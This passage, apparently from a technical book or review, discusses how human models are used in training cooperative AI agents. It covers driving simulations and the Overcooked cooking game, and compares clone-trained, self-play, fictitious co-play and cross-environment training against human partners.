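where δ is now the largest total variation between the real and modelled probabilities of the next state, over all states and actions. The horizon here is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which each further step of delay shrinks the value of a reward. With a tolerance of one unit and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. With δ = 0.5, which was the clone's error when the jar stood on the counter, it is 2.4 steps. Since δ is a maximum, one badly predicted situation can bring the horizon down to this level, however good the average is.

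### The driving study

Swamy and colleagues compared several ways of learning to drive around a person, in a study that has two versions with different tasks. In the 2019 version, the robot car starts behind a human driver and tries to get past. Its reward puts ten times as much weight on progress as the human's. The car does best if it moves only slightly off the centre of the lane and gets the human to make space.

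The "human" is a program that plans five steps ahead. Its objective penalises getting close to the other car, nearing the edge of a lane, making slow progress, steering or accelerating too hard, and leaving the road. The program also receives the robot car's planned actions, which no real driver would have.

The theory-of-mind learner assumes that the human minimises a weighted sum of these costs and estimates only the weights. The black-box learners clone the human's behaviour with a neural network. One uses off-policy data, which the researchers collected in advance by recording the human near another vehicle. The other uses on-policy data, which it collects by repeatedly driving with the human and refitting the network to the results. A model-free learner has no human model and improves its driving by trial and error.

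For each learner that had a human model, the researchers did 30 training runs at every data size and tested the learner from 25 starting positions. They trained the model-free learner only once because it needed so much data.

| Learner | Reward in the overtaking task | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Highest | Least |
| Off-policy black box | Low; never learned to pass | Same recordings as theory of mind |
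| On-policy black box | Almost as high as theory of mind | About 100 times as much as theory of mind |
| Model-free | Below the on-policy black box | Several orders of magnitude more than the black box |

The off-policy network failed when trained on the same recordings that were enough for the theory-of-mind learner. Swamy and colleagues suggest covariate shift as the cause, since the planning car interacted with the human in ways that the recorded vehicle had not. The theory-of-mind learner's estimated weights still applied to these new interactions. They add that the network might have done better if the recorded vehicle had driven more like the planning car.

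The on-policy network did learn to pass, but by switching lanes, and it never quite caught up. Repeated refitting can settle on a model that is accurate about the reactions the car provokes but wrong about those a better manoeuvre would provoke. In the example of the six plans, whenever the robot tries a plan predicted at 8 and gets 5, refitting corrects the prediction. After two or three such failures on average, the robot returns to the familiar plan. But it never tries a plan that the clone wrongly rates at 2, so that mistake stays uncorrected, like the one about the jar the robot never fetched.

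### Two surprises in the merging task

In the 2020 revision, which uses the merging task with the trucks, Swamy and colleagues added a fifth learner, a black box with idealised exploration. The network needed exploration targeted at the right encounters as well as on-policy data. This fits the argument about underestimated plans, since a car whose model doesn't predict that the human will make room has little reason to merge and collect the data that would correct the model. On a real road, someone would have to choose those encounters and stage them with real drivers.

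The other surprise was that the theory-of-mind model succeeded partly because some of its predictions were wrong. The car planned only a short way ahead, and the errors happened to suit short-range planning. Suppose, for example, that the car looks five steps ahead, and that merging lowers its reward by 2 units immediately but raises it by 5 once the human has made room. If the human needs eight steps to make room, a planner using an accurate model counts the loss but not the gain, so the car stays in its blocked lane. If the model wrongly predicts that the human will make room within three steps, the planner counts both, and the car merges and ends up 3 units ahead.

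### When the theory of mind is wrong

In the overtaking task, Swamy and colleagues also changed the simulated human in seven ways that broke the theory-of-mind learner's assumptions, and compared the learner with the on-policy network.

| Change to the simulated human | Result |
|---|---|
| Can't see cars in its blind spots | Theory of mind stays ahead |
| Dislikes having cars in its blind spots | Theory of mind stays ahead |
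| Swerves away if the robot turns slightly towards its lane | Theory of mind stays ahead |
| Can steer and accelerate only half as hard | Both earn less; theory of mind stays ahead |
| Minds a nearby car more in some directions than in others | Network ahead after 900 samples |
| Plans one step ahead instead of five | Network ahead after 500 samples |
| Drives slowly and stops dead if a car comes close behind | Network far ahead |

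The blind spots made little difference because a car that passes from behind is hardly ever in one. The swerving rule had no effect because both cars began in the same lane. In these cases, the learner's theory was wrong about the human in general but right about nearly everything the human did in this task.

In a harder test, the human planned only one step ahead. With about 250 samples, the theory-of-mind car had learned to change lanes, while the network's car still hit the human. With 2,500 samples, the network's car had learned that it could push the human out of the lane they shared, while the theory-of-mind car still changed lanes. Its assumptions ruled out a human like this, so more data could not help. With the panicking human, the network's car changed lanes and passed at full speed, while the theory-of-mind car barely got round the stopped vehicle.

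The researchers also tested models trained on the original human with the altered humans, without retraining. The theory-of-mind models did better than the network in every case, even with altered humans for whom a retrained network would have done much better. The theory-of-mind model is therefore the safer choice when people change and nobody collects new data, but the network can do better when there is plenty of data from the right encounters.

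Swamy and colleagues warn against reading too much into these results. Their alterations to the simulated human may not resemble how real drivers depart from a theory, and they tested only one theory in one kind of task. The study is good evidence that planning can exploit a network's mistakes even when the network has low error on its recordings, but we can infer little from its sample counts about how much data a real assistant would need.

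### Accurate predictions and useful predictions

In the cooking game, a clone that correctly predicts who will fetch the dish but not how quickly people cross the kitchen may be more useful than one that gets only the speed right. Average error doesn't reflect this difference in usefulness because it counts every step equally, and most steps have little influence on the choice of plan.

Yang and colleagues found an extreme case when they trained clones on a simulated cook in many kitchens. An ordinary clone and one that started from an agent trained by self-play had almost the same cross-entropy, but the ordinary clone never delivered a soup, while the other earned rewards much closer to the simulated cook's. People in this game wait in about 55% of time steps, and the ordinary clone had kept its cross-entropy low largely by giving too much probability to waiting. An assistant trained with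 this clone did worse with the simulated cook than an assistant trained by self-play, which had learned nothing about people.

Research on self-driving cars has produced similar findings. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found a large gap between a model's accuracy in predicting recorded traffic and how well a car drives with it. Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested 9,059 real-world scenarios and found only a weak relation between a predictor's average distance error and driving performance. They argue that a planner needs predictions of every manoeuvre another driver might plausibly make at a busy crossing, whereas one accurate predicted path is enough on a motorway.

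Model size isn't a reliable guide to driving performance either. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) combined several traffic predictors with two planners and also built smaller versions of the predictors. In some cases, a version with up to 86% fewer parameters led to equally good or better driving. Consistency mattered as well as accuracy, since a planner has to cope with predictions that change from one moment to the next. The other road users in these simulations replayed their recorded movements whatever the car did. A more accurate predictor can therefore fail to be more useful even when the assistant has no influence on people. The study didn't measure how much worse this problem gets when the assistant does influence them.

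### When does a wrong prediction still lead to the right action?

Suppose the predicted value of every plan is within e of its true value. The assistant chooses the plan with the highest predicted value, so that plan's true value is at most 2e below the best plan's. If the best plan leads all others by more than 2e, the assistant must choose it. In the example with six plans, e is 3 and the familiar plan leads by only 1, so this guarantee does not apply. A mistake that raises or lowers every plan's predicted value equally is also harmless, because it leaves their order unchanged.

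Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose true values are equally spaced, with random errors of standard deviation 1 in the estimates. Their 2007 correction to the original paper gives these figures:

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

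Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, but a wrong choice then loses nothing. When the best option is 1 unit better than the next best, the decision-maker chooses wrongly 27% of the time and loses at least 1 unit each time, so the average regret is at least 0.27. When it is 3 units better, mistakes are so rare that the same calculation gives only 0.06. An assistant should therefore be fairly safe when one plan is obviously best or when the plans are about equally good.

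Researchers dispute how strong the selection effect is in practice. Bastani and colleagues simulated an agency that assigns refugees to 43 places, and they generated the data so that no assignment could raise the overall employment rate. Models trained on 33,000 simulated refugees still predicted gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22% to 75% using similar methods. The simulation shows that these methods can predict large gains where there are none, but it does not show that the gains reported from real data were false.

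Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, responded by checking the model against the actual employment of refugees who had, by chance, gone to the place the algorithm would have chosen. In the original study's data, 33.7% of refugees had found work. The model predicted that matching would raise this by 13.2 percentage points, and three methods that use actual outcomes estimated gains of 9.6, 10.8 and 14.2 points. The researchers suggest that their models pull extreme predictions towards the average, which would remove much of the overestimation before the algorithm chooses placements. Some of these researchers had originally proposed the matching scheme, and their estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of −4.5 to 23.6 around the 9.6-point gain. Still, their results are evidence against assuming that every optimised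 plan rests on an overestimate.

Planning only a few steps ahead can also limit the damage. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a controller that plans with a learned model of its environment. In a simulated task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, its predicted and actual returns stayed close over ten test episodes for each of three training runs. The paper tentatively attributes this to the controller looking only a few steps ahead and replanning after every step. An assistant that replans can likewise take into account what the person has just done, so a wrong prediction need not spoil the rest of the session. This helps less when the first step is hard to undo, as when a car has already pulled out in front of another driver.

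## What happened when cooking agents met real people?

By 2019, agents trained mostly against copies of themselves had done well against human experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft. Carroll and colleagues argued that switching from artificial to human opponents had done little harm because these games are competitive. They predicted that switching from artificial to human partners would hurt the performance of cooperative agents.

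The reason lies in their two small games, in which a human mistake gave the competitive agent 7 points instead of the expected 3, and the cooperative agent 1 instead of 8. In each, the agent goes left or right, and then the human does the same. Let r(a, b) be the agent's reward when it plays a and the human replies with b. In the competitive game, an agent that picks the action a* with the best worst case is sure of

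r(a*, b) ≥ v for every reply b, where v = maxₐ min_b r(a, b).

Here v is 3. It is a floor, so the human's mistakes can only push the reward up.

In the cooperative game, the agent expected 8 points from going left, the most it could get, but got 1, the worst result in the game. If the human makes the best reply with probability p, going left is worth 8p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 7p on average. If going right paid 5 whatever the human did, going left would be the better choice only if p were above 4/7, or about 57%. An agent that assumes p is 1 always goes left. A human model is a way to estimate p.

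Self-play can also produce conventions that outsiders would not guess. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Some agents trained together learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play. Teams of people and AI agents had done well in Dota and in a capture-the-flag game, but Carroll and colleagues thought the agents' individual skill might explain this. They designed their cooking game so that skill alone would not be enough.

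### Recording the cooks

The researchers recruited pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and recorded them playing together for about 1,200 time steps per kitchen. They threw out recordings that ended early and those with very low scores, roughly below what one person could achieve alone.

| Kitchen | Lowest score kept | Recordings kept | Clones playing with themselves |
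|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 220 | 16 | Mostly close to an average person |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 280 | 17 | Mostly close to an average person |
| Coordination Ring | 150 | 16 | Mostly close to an average person |
| Forced Coordination | 160 | 12 | Well below |
| Counter Circuit | 180 | 15 | Well below |

Each recording shows two cooks, so it yields two single-player recordings. That makes about 36,000 steps per kitchen, which is very little for a neural network. To help the clones generalise, the researchers described each state with 64 hand-made features instead of giving the clones the whole kitchen as input. These features include the cook's position and direction, and the relative positions of the other player, the serving area, the dispensers and the nearest onion, dish and soup. They also include the location of a pot in each condition, from empty to ready. Each clone was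 a small network with two layers of 64 units.

These choices limit what a clone can learn. Because the features describe only the nearest dish, a kitchen with one dish on a counter can look almost the same to the clone as a kitchen with many. The network also has no memory, so it can't respond to anything its partner did earlier unless the effect is still visible.

The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other. The researchers added a rule that made a clone take a random action after three steps in the same position. They saw no sign that the rule changed the clones' behaviour in other ways.

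The recordings themselves may be flawed. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) suggests that the game ran too fast for people to react at every step, which would explain why clones trained on this data spend most of their time standing still. This is a guess, but it fits Yang and colleagues' finding that people wait in more than half of all steps. If it is right, the clones are partly reproducing human reaction delays as if people had chosen to wait.

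### A test partner with the same blind spots

For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues randomly split the recordings in half. They used one half to build the clone for training assistants and the other to build the human proxy for testing them. They trained five versions of each and chose a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training clone, because a clone usually does worse than the people it imitates.

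This split does little to expose gaps in the data. Suppose that one pair of cooks in twenty plays unusually. With 16 recordings, each clone learns from eight, and the chance that none of the eight contains the unusual play is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. So when the play is absent from the training clone's recordings, it is also absent from the proxy's about two times out of three. Anything people do only with a machine partner is absent from both sets, since every recording shows two people. Both clones also use the same features, lack memory and follow the same rule about which recordings to discard.

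In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared the published clones with the original recordings in three kitchens. For every game, they calculated each cook's share of the onions put in the pots and of the soups delivered. People divided the work in many ways, but the clones' games covered only a narrow part of that range. An assistant could therefore score well with the clones without encountering anyone who, say, cooks everything and delivers nothing.

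More recent work on Hanabi shows that a clone tends to lose people's rarer habits. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured how much less often a player's cards fail than the literal content of the hints would predict. The difference, in percentage points, indicates how much the players convey by convention. They trained a clone on 1,700 games between people. The clone kept the most common convention, which is to play the newest card right after a hint about its colour. But when a colour hint touched a different card from the one the player then played, people's plays failed 61.3 points less often than the literal content predicted, while the clone's failed 5.7 points more often. Such plays make up only about 1% of the data.

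They also trained a clone on an AI player's games, using the same network and about the same amount of data, and it kept most of the AI player's conventions. The method can therefore work, and the human clone lost what it had rarely seen. A second clone fitted to another sample of the same size would probably lose the same things. More data should help, since the AI player's clone improved steadily between 1,858 and 20,000 games. The cooking clones learned from about eight games each, while some Hanabi proxies now in use learned from more than 147,000.

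In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), Liang, Chen and colleagues tested some cooking agents with a proxy. They tested agents trained against a clone only with human partners, because such agents can easily exploit the proxy score without being any better with people. Few researchers have been so strict. According to *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a set of tools for testing cooperation with strangers, proxies built from the 2019 recordings were the most common test partners in this research. Zhang, Liang and colleagues still used them in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026), alongside 73 real players.

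### Results with the simulated partner

Carroll and colleagues compared several kinds of agent. One learned by self-play and another by population-based training, in which three agents practise with one another and a mutated copy of the best regularly replaces the worst. The imitation agent was the training clone itself, playing the assistant's part. The clone-trained agent used reinforcement learning, with the training clone as its partner.

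When that last agent practised with a competent clone from the start, it usually learned to let the clone do all the work. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, where neither cook can earn anything alone, the researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the clone.

For reference, the researchers also trained an agent with the test proxy itself and called its score the "gold standard". Scores in the reinforcement-learning experiments are averages over 100 games of 400 steps each. The planners played for 100 steps, so the researchers multiplied the planners' scores by four.

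| Agent | Partner it trained with or planned for | Result with the test proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copy of itself | Far below its score with itself; struggled to match the imitation agent |
| Population-based | Two other agents | About the same as self-play |
| Imitation | None | Mostly between self-play and the clone-trained agent |
| Clone-trained | Training clone | Well above self-play, nearer the gold standard |
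| Joint planner | Perfect partner | Far below the gold standard |
| Planner with a human model | Training clone | Often little or no reward |
| Planner with the right model | Test proxy | Gold standard for planning |

The self-play agent's drop has two parts. Let V(x, y) be the average reward when x plays with y. Then

V(self, self) − V(self, proxy) = [V(self, self) − V(gold, proxy)] + [V(gold, proxy) − V(self, proxy)].

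The first bracket is what any team loses because the proxy is a worse cook than the agent's copy. The second is what the agent loses by failing to coordinate with this particular partner. Both were substantial, so the proxy's poor cooking doesn't explain the whole loss. The clone-trained agent still falls short of the gold standard because the two clones differ. That gap probably understates the problem with real people, because the training clone is almost certainly more like the other clone than like a person.

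The Asymmetric Advantages kitchen was the exception. In one of its two starting positions, a team with the proxy outscored a team of two AI agents. The researchers suspect that the proxy's role in that position is hard to learn by reinforcement learning.

### The planner that went round in circles

The planners could run in only two kitchens because the calculations took so long. The joint planner works out the best moves for both cooks, makes its own first move, then plans again based on what the partner did. It lost most of its points through bad timing, because it planned for a partner who always took the quickest path, but the proxy was much slower.

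The planner with a human model should have corrected this, and it did when it had an exact copy of the proxy. When it used the training clone instead, the two cooks often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. To keep the calculations manageable, the researchers had made both the planner and the clones deterministic, so each always did the same thing in the same situation.

Suppose the two cooks meet in a narrow gap, and the planner waits because its model predicts that the partner will step aside. If the partner stays put, nothing in the kitchen has changed, so the planner makes the same prediction and waits again. Replanning after every step can't break the loop, because the planner uses the same wrong model each time and doesn't update it when the prediction fails.

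The reinforcement-learning agent had trained with a clone from the same data and did well with the same kind of proxy. It therefore tolerated a modelling error similar to the one that was disastrous for the planner. Randomness probably accounts for some of the difference, since cooks that sometimes vary their moves don't repeat a loop for ever. The planner's failure shows how badly a small error can end, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen with people, who would eventually get bored of standing in a gap and move.

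### Sixty people

For the user study, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59, again on Mechanical Turk. Each played with one kind of agent (self-play, population-based or clone-trained) in all five kitchens, for 400 steps per kitchen. The clone-trained agent scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. In some cases, it also did significantly better with a person than two people did together.

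An analysis of variance, which tests whether the differences between groups are larger than chance would produce, found a significant effect of the kind of agent, with F(2, 224) = 6.49 and p < .01. The clone-trained agent did significantly better than the agents trained by self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01). The figure 224 is far larger than the number of people, so the test must have counted games. Games by the same person tend to resemble one another, so these values probably understate the true uncertainty somewhat. One of Carroll and colleagues' reviewers also noted that the error bars overlapped in all but two kitchens.

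All the players went through the kitchens in the same order, so practice could have improved their later scores. This makes comparisons between kitchens less reliable, but it doesn't favour any one agent.

The result also depends on which games are included. The researchers removed 41 of at most 300: 15 with the clone-trained agent, 15 with the population-based agent and 11 with the self-play agent. A few were broken, and in many others people watched the agent or got in its way instead of really trying to cook, perhaps to see how it would react, since they knew it was an AI. With these games included, the effect falls to F(2, 250) = 4.10 (p ≈ 0.018, though the paper prints p < .01), and the advantage over self-play is just short of significant (p = .06).

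The discarded games may be the most informative ones for studying distribution shift, though leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is to compare how well agents play with people who want to make soup. The clones had learned from pairs of people cooperating, but in these games people did things they would be unlikely to do with a human partner. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes how the published agents, including the clone-trained one, respond to this kind of play. When a person leaves plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the agents stand in a corner or keep putting down and picking up the same onion, although they could easily make another soup.

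An agent's average reward in ordinary games easily misses such failures. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) tested cooking agents in awkward situations designed by hand, such as playing with a partner who has stopped moving, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*. None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning passed more than 65% of the tests, and an agent's average reward poorly predicted its test result.

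### Why people narrowed the gap

The clone-trained agent's lead was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learn how to handle a difficult partner, which the proxy cannot do. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always delivered soup by moving right and then down, even when a person in the top right corner was blocking its way. Moving down first would have avoided them. People learned the agent's route during the game and kept out of the corner.

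This response shift mostly helps the self-play agent, because that agent has the most rigid habits for people to learn. The clone-trained agent needs less of this help and can't make use of it, since it practised with a clone that never learns. A human-agent team may therefore score well because the person adapted. Liang and colleagues asked their players to rate each agent because a score doesn't show how difficult the agent was to play with.

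The training clone was also a worse model of real people than of the proxy. A third reason for the smaller lead is that the two sets of results came from different agents. After the user study, the researchers improved the agents' training settings and reran the simulations, but not the study. Nobody can tell from the published scores how much of the difference this explains.

### Two faults that look alike

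The self-play agent and the clone-trained agent both had trouble with people, but for different reasons. The self-play agent had not been trained on human play. In Asymmetric Advantages, it had learned to use only the top pot, whereas people use both, so it would wait for the person to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. This situation is ordinary for two human cooks, and any recording of them would have shown it. The clone-trained agent learned to use whichever pot suited the moment.

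The same fault appears in Coordination Ring. For each part of the job, the self-play agent usually acted as if both cooks would go round the loop in one particular direction. People have no such preference, so the two kept colliding until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent could both lead and follow. It kept to the shorter way when carrying a dish to a finished soup, but tended to fit in with the person's route when bringing onions. These are the researchers' impressions from watching games, not measurements.

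The agent trained with a clone of human play had weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Carroll and colleagues blame the clone, which was a very poor model of people in those two kitchens. But the clones for these kitchens already did badly when they played with themselves, so their faults were there before any assistant had changed the situation. Limited data, the hand-made features or small errors that build up over a game could each have caused those faults.

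Reinforcement learning didn't work well in the first setting of Asymmetric Advantages, and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner. A better human model might not have helped.

The researchers also used cross-entropy to measure how well different models predicted what people did in the games with AI agents. The self-play and population-based agents predicted people poorly, while the training clone and the proxy remained decent predictors. This supports the explanation of the self-play agent's failure, since an agent that practises with its copy is in effect using that copy as its human model.

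The measurement understated the errors of the bad predictors because the researchers treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. This capped the penalty for one step at ln 1000, about 6.9. Without the cap, a model that gave the person's move a probability of one in a billion would have received a penalty of 20.7. The self-play and population-based agents most often made the mistake of giving a very low probability to the move the person made. The clones never gave that move a probability much below 1%, so the presence of an assistant did not lead them into such extreme errors.

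Distribution shift may still have made the clone's predictions worse. Measuring this would require comparing the clone's loss on new games between two people with its loss on games between a person and an agent. The published comparison instead tests different predictors on the same human-AI games, so it shows that the clone was better than the alternatives but not how much accuracy it had lost. It also averages over all steps, which can hide mistakes about the few that matter most.

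The study is therefore strong evidence that an agent needs some information about its human partner, and that even a crude clone can supply some of it. It is much weaker evidence about shift that the assistant causes. Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning will exploit a clone's errors in unfamiliar situations, and they propose collecting new games with the current agent and refitting the clone, much as DAgger does. They did not test whether this would have solved the agent's problems in the two difficult kitchens.

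### The authors' own doubt

Carroll and colleagues offer another explanation for their main result. A clone acts more randomly than an agent trained by self-play, so practising with it exposes the assistant to a wider variety of situations. Perhaps that variety helped the assistant, and the clone's resemblance to a person didn't matter.

They thought this unlikely. Population-based training is supposed to make agents more robust, but it did no better than self-play. The joint planner also did badly with the proxy, even though it can plan from any situation.

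Neither reason is conclusive. The population had only three members, which shared a network design and were trained together, so they may not have varied much. The planner is better evidence, because it shows that an agent can be prepared for every state of the kitchen and still fail if it assumes a perfect partner. But it ran in only two kitchens, and it lost many of its points by misjudging the partner's speed. An agent might learn to avoid that mistake by practising with any slow or clumsy partner, human-like or not.

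As a more direct test, the researchers proposed training one agent by self-play in many kitchens, so that habits suited to a single layout no longer work, and seeing whether it learns to cooperate with people without any human data. Others have since run this test.

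## Did the cooking agents lack human data or variety of situations?

Carroll and colleagues' doubt about their own result leaves two explanations for why the clone helped. It may have helped because it resembled a person, in which case designers need recordings of people. Or it may have helped because it led the agent into a wider range of situations. If so, designers can produce that variety without recording anyone, and some failures that looked like ignorance of people were caused by the assistant's lack of practice in unfamiliar states.

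The two explanations predict different results. If the agents lacked human data, an agent with broad experience but no recordings of people should still do badly with people, and a clone of human play should be a better practice partner than an equally varied partner that doesn't act like a person. If they lacked variety, two agents trained separately by self-play should fail with each other, even though no person is involved, and almost any broader practice should help.

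Most of the training methods in this debate fit one formula. The agent's policy π maximises

J(π) = average of V(π, p, s₀, k),

where V is the pair's total reward, p is the practice partner, s₀ is the state in which a practice game starts and k is the kitchen. In ordinary self-play, p is a copy of π, s₀ is always the normal starting position and k is a single kitchen. Carroll and colleagues changed only p. Other researchers have since varied the starting states, the partners and the kitchens without using any human data.

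### New starting states, same partner

*OvercookedV2* tests the variety explanation by changing only the starting state, s₀. Ten agents learn the game by self-play. At ten points during training, a program pairs every agent with every other, lets them play and stores every tenth state. Each agent then resumes practising with copies of itself, but every practice game starts from a random stored state. The paper calls this state augmentation. The agents get the same total amount of practice as ordinary self-play agents.

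Two different agents never learn together, because they could settle on shared habits, and a good joint score might then only mean that they had adapted to each other. With state augmentation, an agent can be placed in a position that a stranger helped to create, but its partner is still a copy of itself. The agent therefore practises in unusual positions but learns very little about what a stranger would do next.

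| Kitchen | Self-play: with a copy | With other agents | Gap | Augmented: with a copy | With other agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

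In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, ordinary self-play agents lose more than half their score when paired with another agent trained in exactly the same way, so human quirks can't explain the loss. In Forced Coordination, augmentation nearly closes the gap between agents' scores with their own copies and with other agents. A large gap remains in Coordination Ring, partly because the agents also got better at playing with their own copies. Their score with other agents in that layout doubled, to within 16 points of what ordinary agents earn with their own copies. But augmented agents still lose about a quarter of their score in both Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The paper's conclusion that poor coverage of states explains most of the failure fits Forced Coordination better than the other two layouts.

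The experiment involved no people and would be harder to repeat with them. The ten agents whose games supplied the starting states were also the partners in the final test, so each agent had practised in positions that its test partners tend to create. The equivalent for people would be to start practice from situations that arose in games with real players. In Cramped Room, the ten agents already played so alike that the stored states can't have added much. Yet the agents from the 2019 study get stuck in this kitchen when a person leaves plates on the counters, so a small gap between agents is weak evidence that they are ready for people.

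### What practice can't teach

The same paper uses a guessing game to show how a lack of practice can look like a failure to coordinate. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, numbered from 0. Button a lights bulb 2a if the animal is a cat and bulb 2a + 1 if it is a dog. Bob sees only the bulb and guesses the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one.

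Bob can always win, because an even-numbered bulb means a cat whichever button Alice pressed. But if his training partner always pressed button 3, he has only seen bulbs 6 and 7. A new Alice who presses button 5 lights bulb 10 or 11, which Bob never saw in training. Ten pairs trained by self-play did well together but failed when the researchers swapped partners. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with everyone.

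If the rules change so that each button lights its own bulb, whatever the animal, a pair can still win by both treating button 0 as "cat" and button 1 as "dog", but the opposite code works equally well. Bob learns nothing from an Alice who presses at random, since the bulb carries no information about the animal. From many Alices who each have their own code, he learns only that codes differ. To win with a stranger, he needs time to work out her code, or evidence that most people use the same one.

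*OvercookedV2* adds new kitchens that pose this kind of problem. Often only one cook can see which soup to make, and a wrong delivery costs 20 points. In one kitchen, the cooks' only feedback is whether a delivery was correct, so they have to invent signals as they go. Self-play agents scored −81 there with partners they hadn't trained with, and state augmentation raised this only to −55. In another kitchen, a cook can work out the recipe by watching which ingredients the partner puts in the pot. Augmentation raised the score there from 36 to 112, but in a larger version only from 40 to 60. None of the paper's methods scored nearly as well with unfamiliar partners as in self-play.

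### Many partners, none of them human

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced fictitious co-play, the best-known attempt to do without human data, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and kept three versions of each: the untrained network, a version from when it earned about half its final reward, and the finished agent. They then trained a new agent with all 96 as partners. These partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

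The separate training runs give partners with different habits, such as going clockwise or anticlockwise round a loop, and the three versions of each partner give different levels of skill. The variation in skill mattered a great deal. A human proxy and an agent that had practised with all three versions together delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had practised only with fully trained partners. Practising with all three versions of only four partners gave 8.4.

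This fits the 2019 study, where planners lost points because they expected a partner who always took the quickest path. Strouse and colleagues found that people seldom move in this game, but a self-play agent rarely encounters a partner that stands still. Half-trained and untrained partners often do. They imitate people poorly in most respects, but like people, they get in the way and leave jobs unfinished. The agent trained with them also used both cooking pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly preferred one.

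In the test with people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Games with the fictitious co-play agent had more deliveries than games with agents trained by self-play, together in a population, or with a clone (p < 0.001 for each). Participants also preferred it to all three, though the preference over the clone-trained agent was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047).

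Carroll and colleagues doubted that variety was enough, partly because their population-based agents performed poorly. The study also weakens that reason, because those agents learned together in a group of three, which produces far less variety than training partners separately and including unskilled ones.

Strouse and colleagues' comparison of 96 simulated partners with a single human clone is less convincing as evidence against human data, because the clone had so little data. They recorded only five games per kitchen and used half the data for the training clone, whereas Carroll and colleagues' clones learned from about eight games each. Even so, the agent trained with that clone did better with people than the self-play agent did (p < 0.001).

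### Partners who want something else

The partners in fictitious co-play vary in skill, but all are trained to maximise the game's reward, and people may have other preferences. Yu and colleagues built a kitchen in which the tomatoes are far from the pots, so onion soup is the efficient choice. All their fictitious co-play partners learned to cook onions. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent trained with those partners added onions and ruined the dish.

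Their method, hidden-utility self-play, gives each practice partner a private reward:

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m.

Each φ counts an event, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the weights w are random, so one partner might like tomatoes and another might dislike carrying dishes. The researchers trained partners with many sets of weights, discarded those that behaved alike and mixed the rest with partners that pursue the game's own reward. They then trained the final agent with the whole pool.

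With a scripted partner who only put tomatoes in the pot, this agent earned 278 points, compared with 16 to 23 for the others. The researchers then divided 60 volunteers into five groups, one for each kitchen. In the tomato kitchen, only the new agent correctly added a tomato to a person's half-made tomato soup. When people cooked onions, it scored about the same as the others. In a kitchen with several kinds of order, it earned 383 points, against 324 for the next best. All the agents scored similarly in two of the original onion kitchens, but the new agent did significantly better in Counter Circuit.

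Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, there is some private reward that explains it. This makes the method very general in principle, but it doesn't show which rewards real people have. In practice, the designers choose the events. They knew that tomatoes might matter because they had designed the kitchen that way. The agent could still be unprepared for a habit that matches no event on their list.

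### Many kitchens, one partner

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested self-play in many kitchens, as Carroll and colleagues had proposed. Their generator can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and they excluded the five standard ones from training.

A simpler task shows why training on varied layouts might help an agent work with strangers. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn a reward for standing on different green squares. Self-play in a single layout can teach one agent always to go up and the other always to go down, which fails if a stranger has learned the reverse. When the starting positions and green squares vary during training, always going up no longer works, so the agent has to take account of where its partner is. An agent trained this way earned 93% of the maximum with strangers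 in the original layout, which it had never seen. Perfect coordination would have earned 95.5%.

Eighty people played the cooking game, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. The agent trained in many kitchens scored significantly higher with them than fictitious co-play did, even though fictitious co-play had trained in those two kitchens. It also collided with people least often and got the best ratings for cooperation. So self-play without human data can produce a reasonable partner, as the variety explanation predicts.

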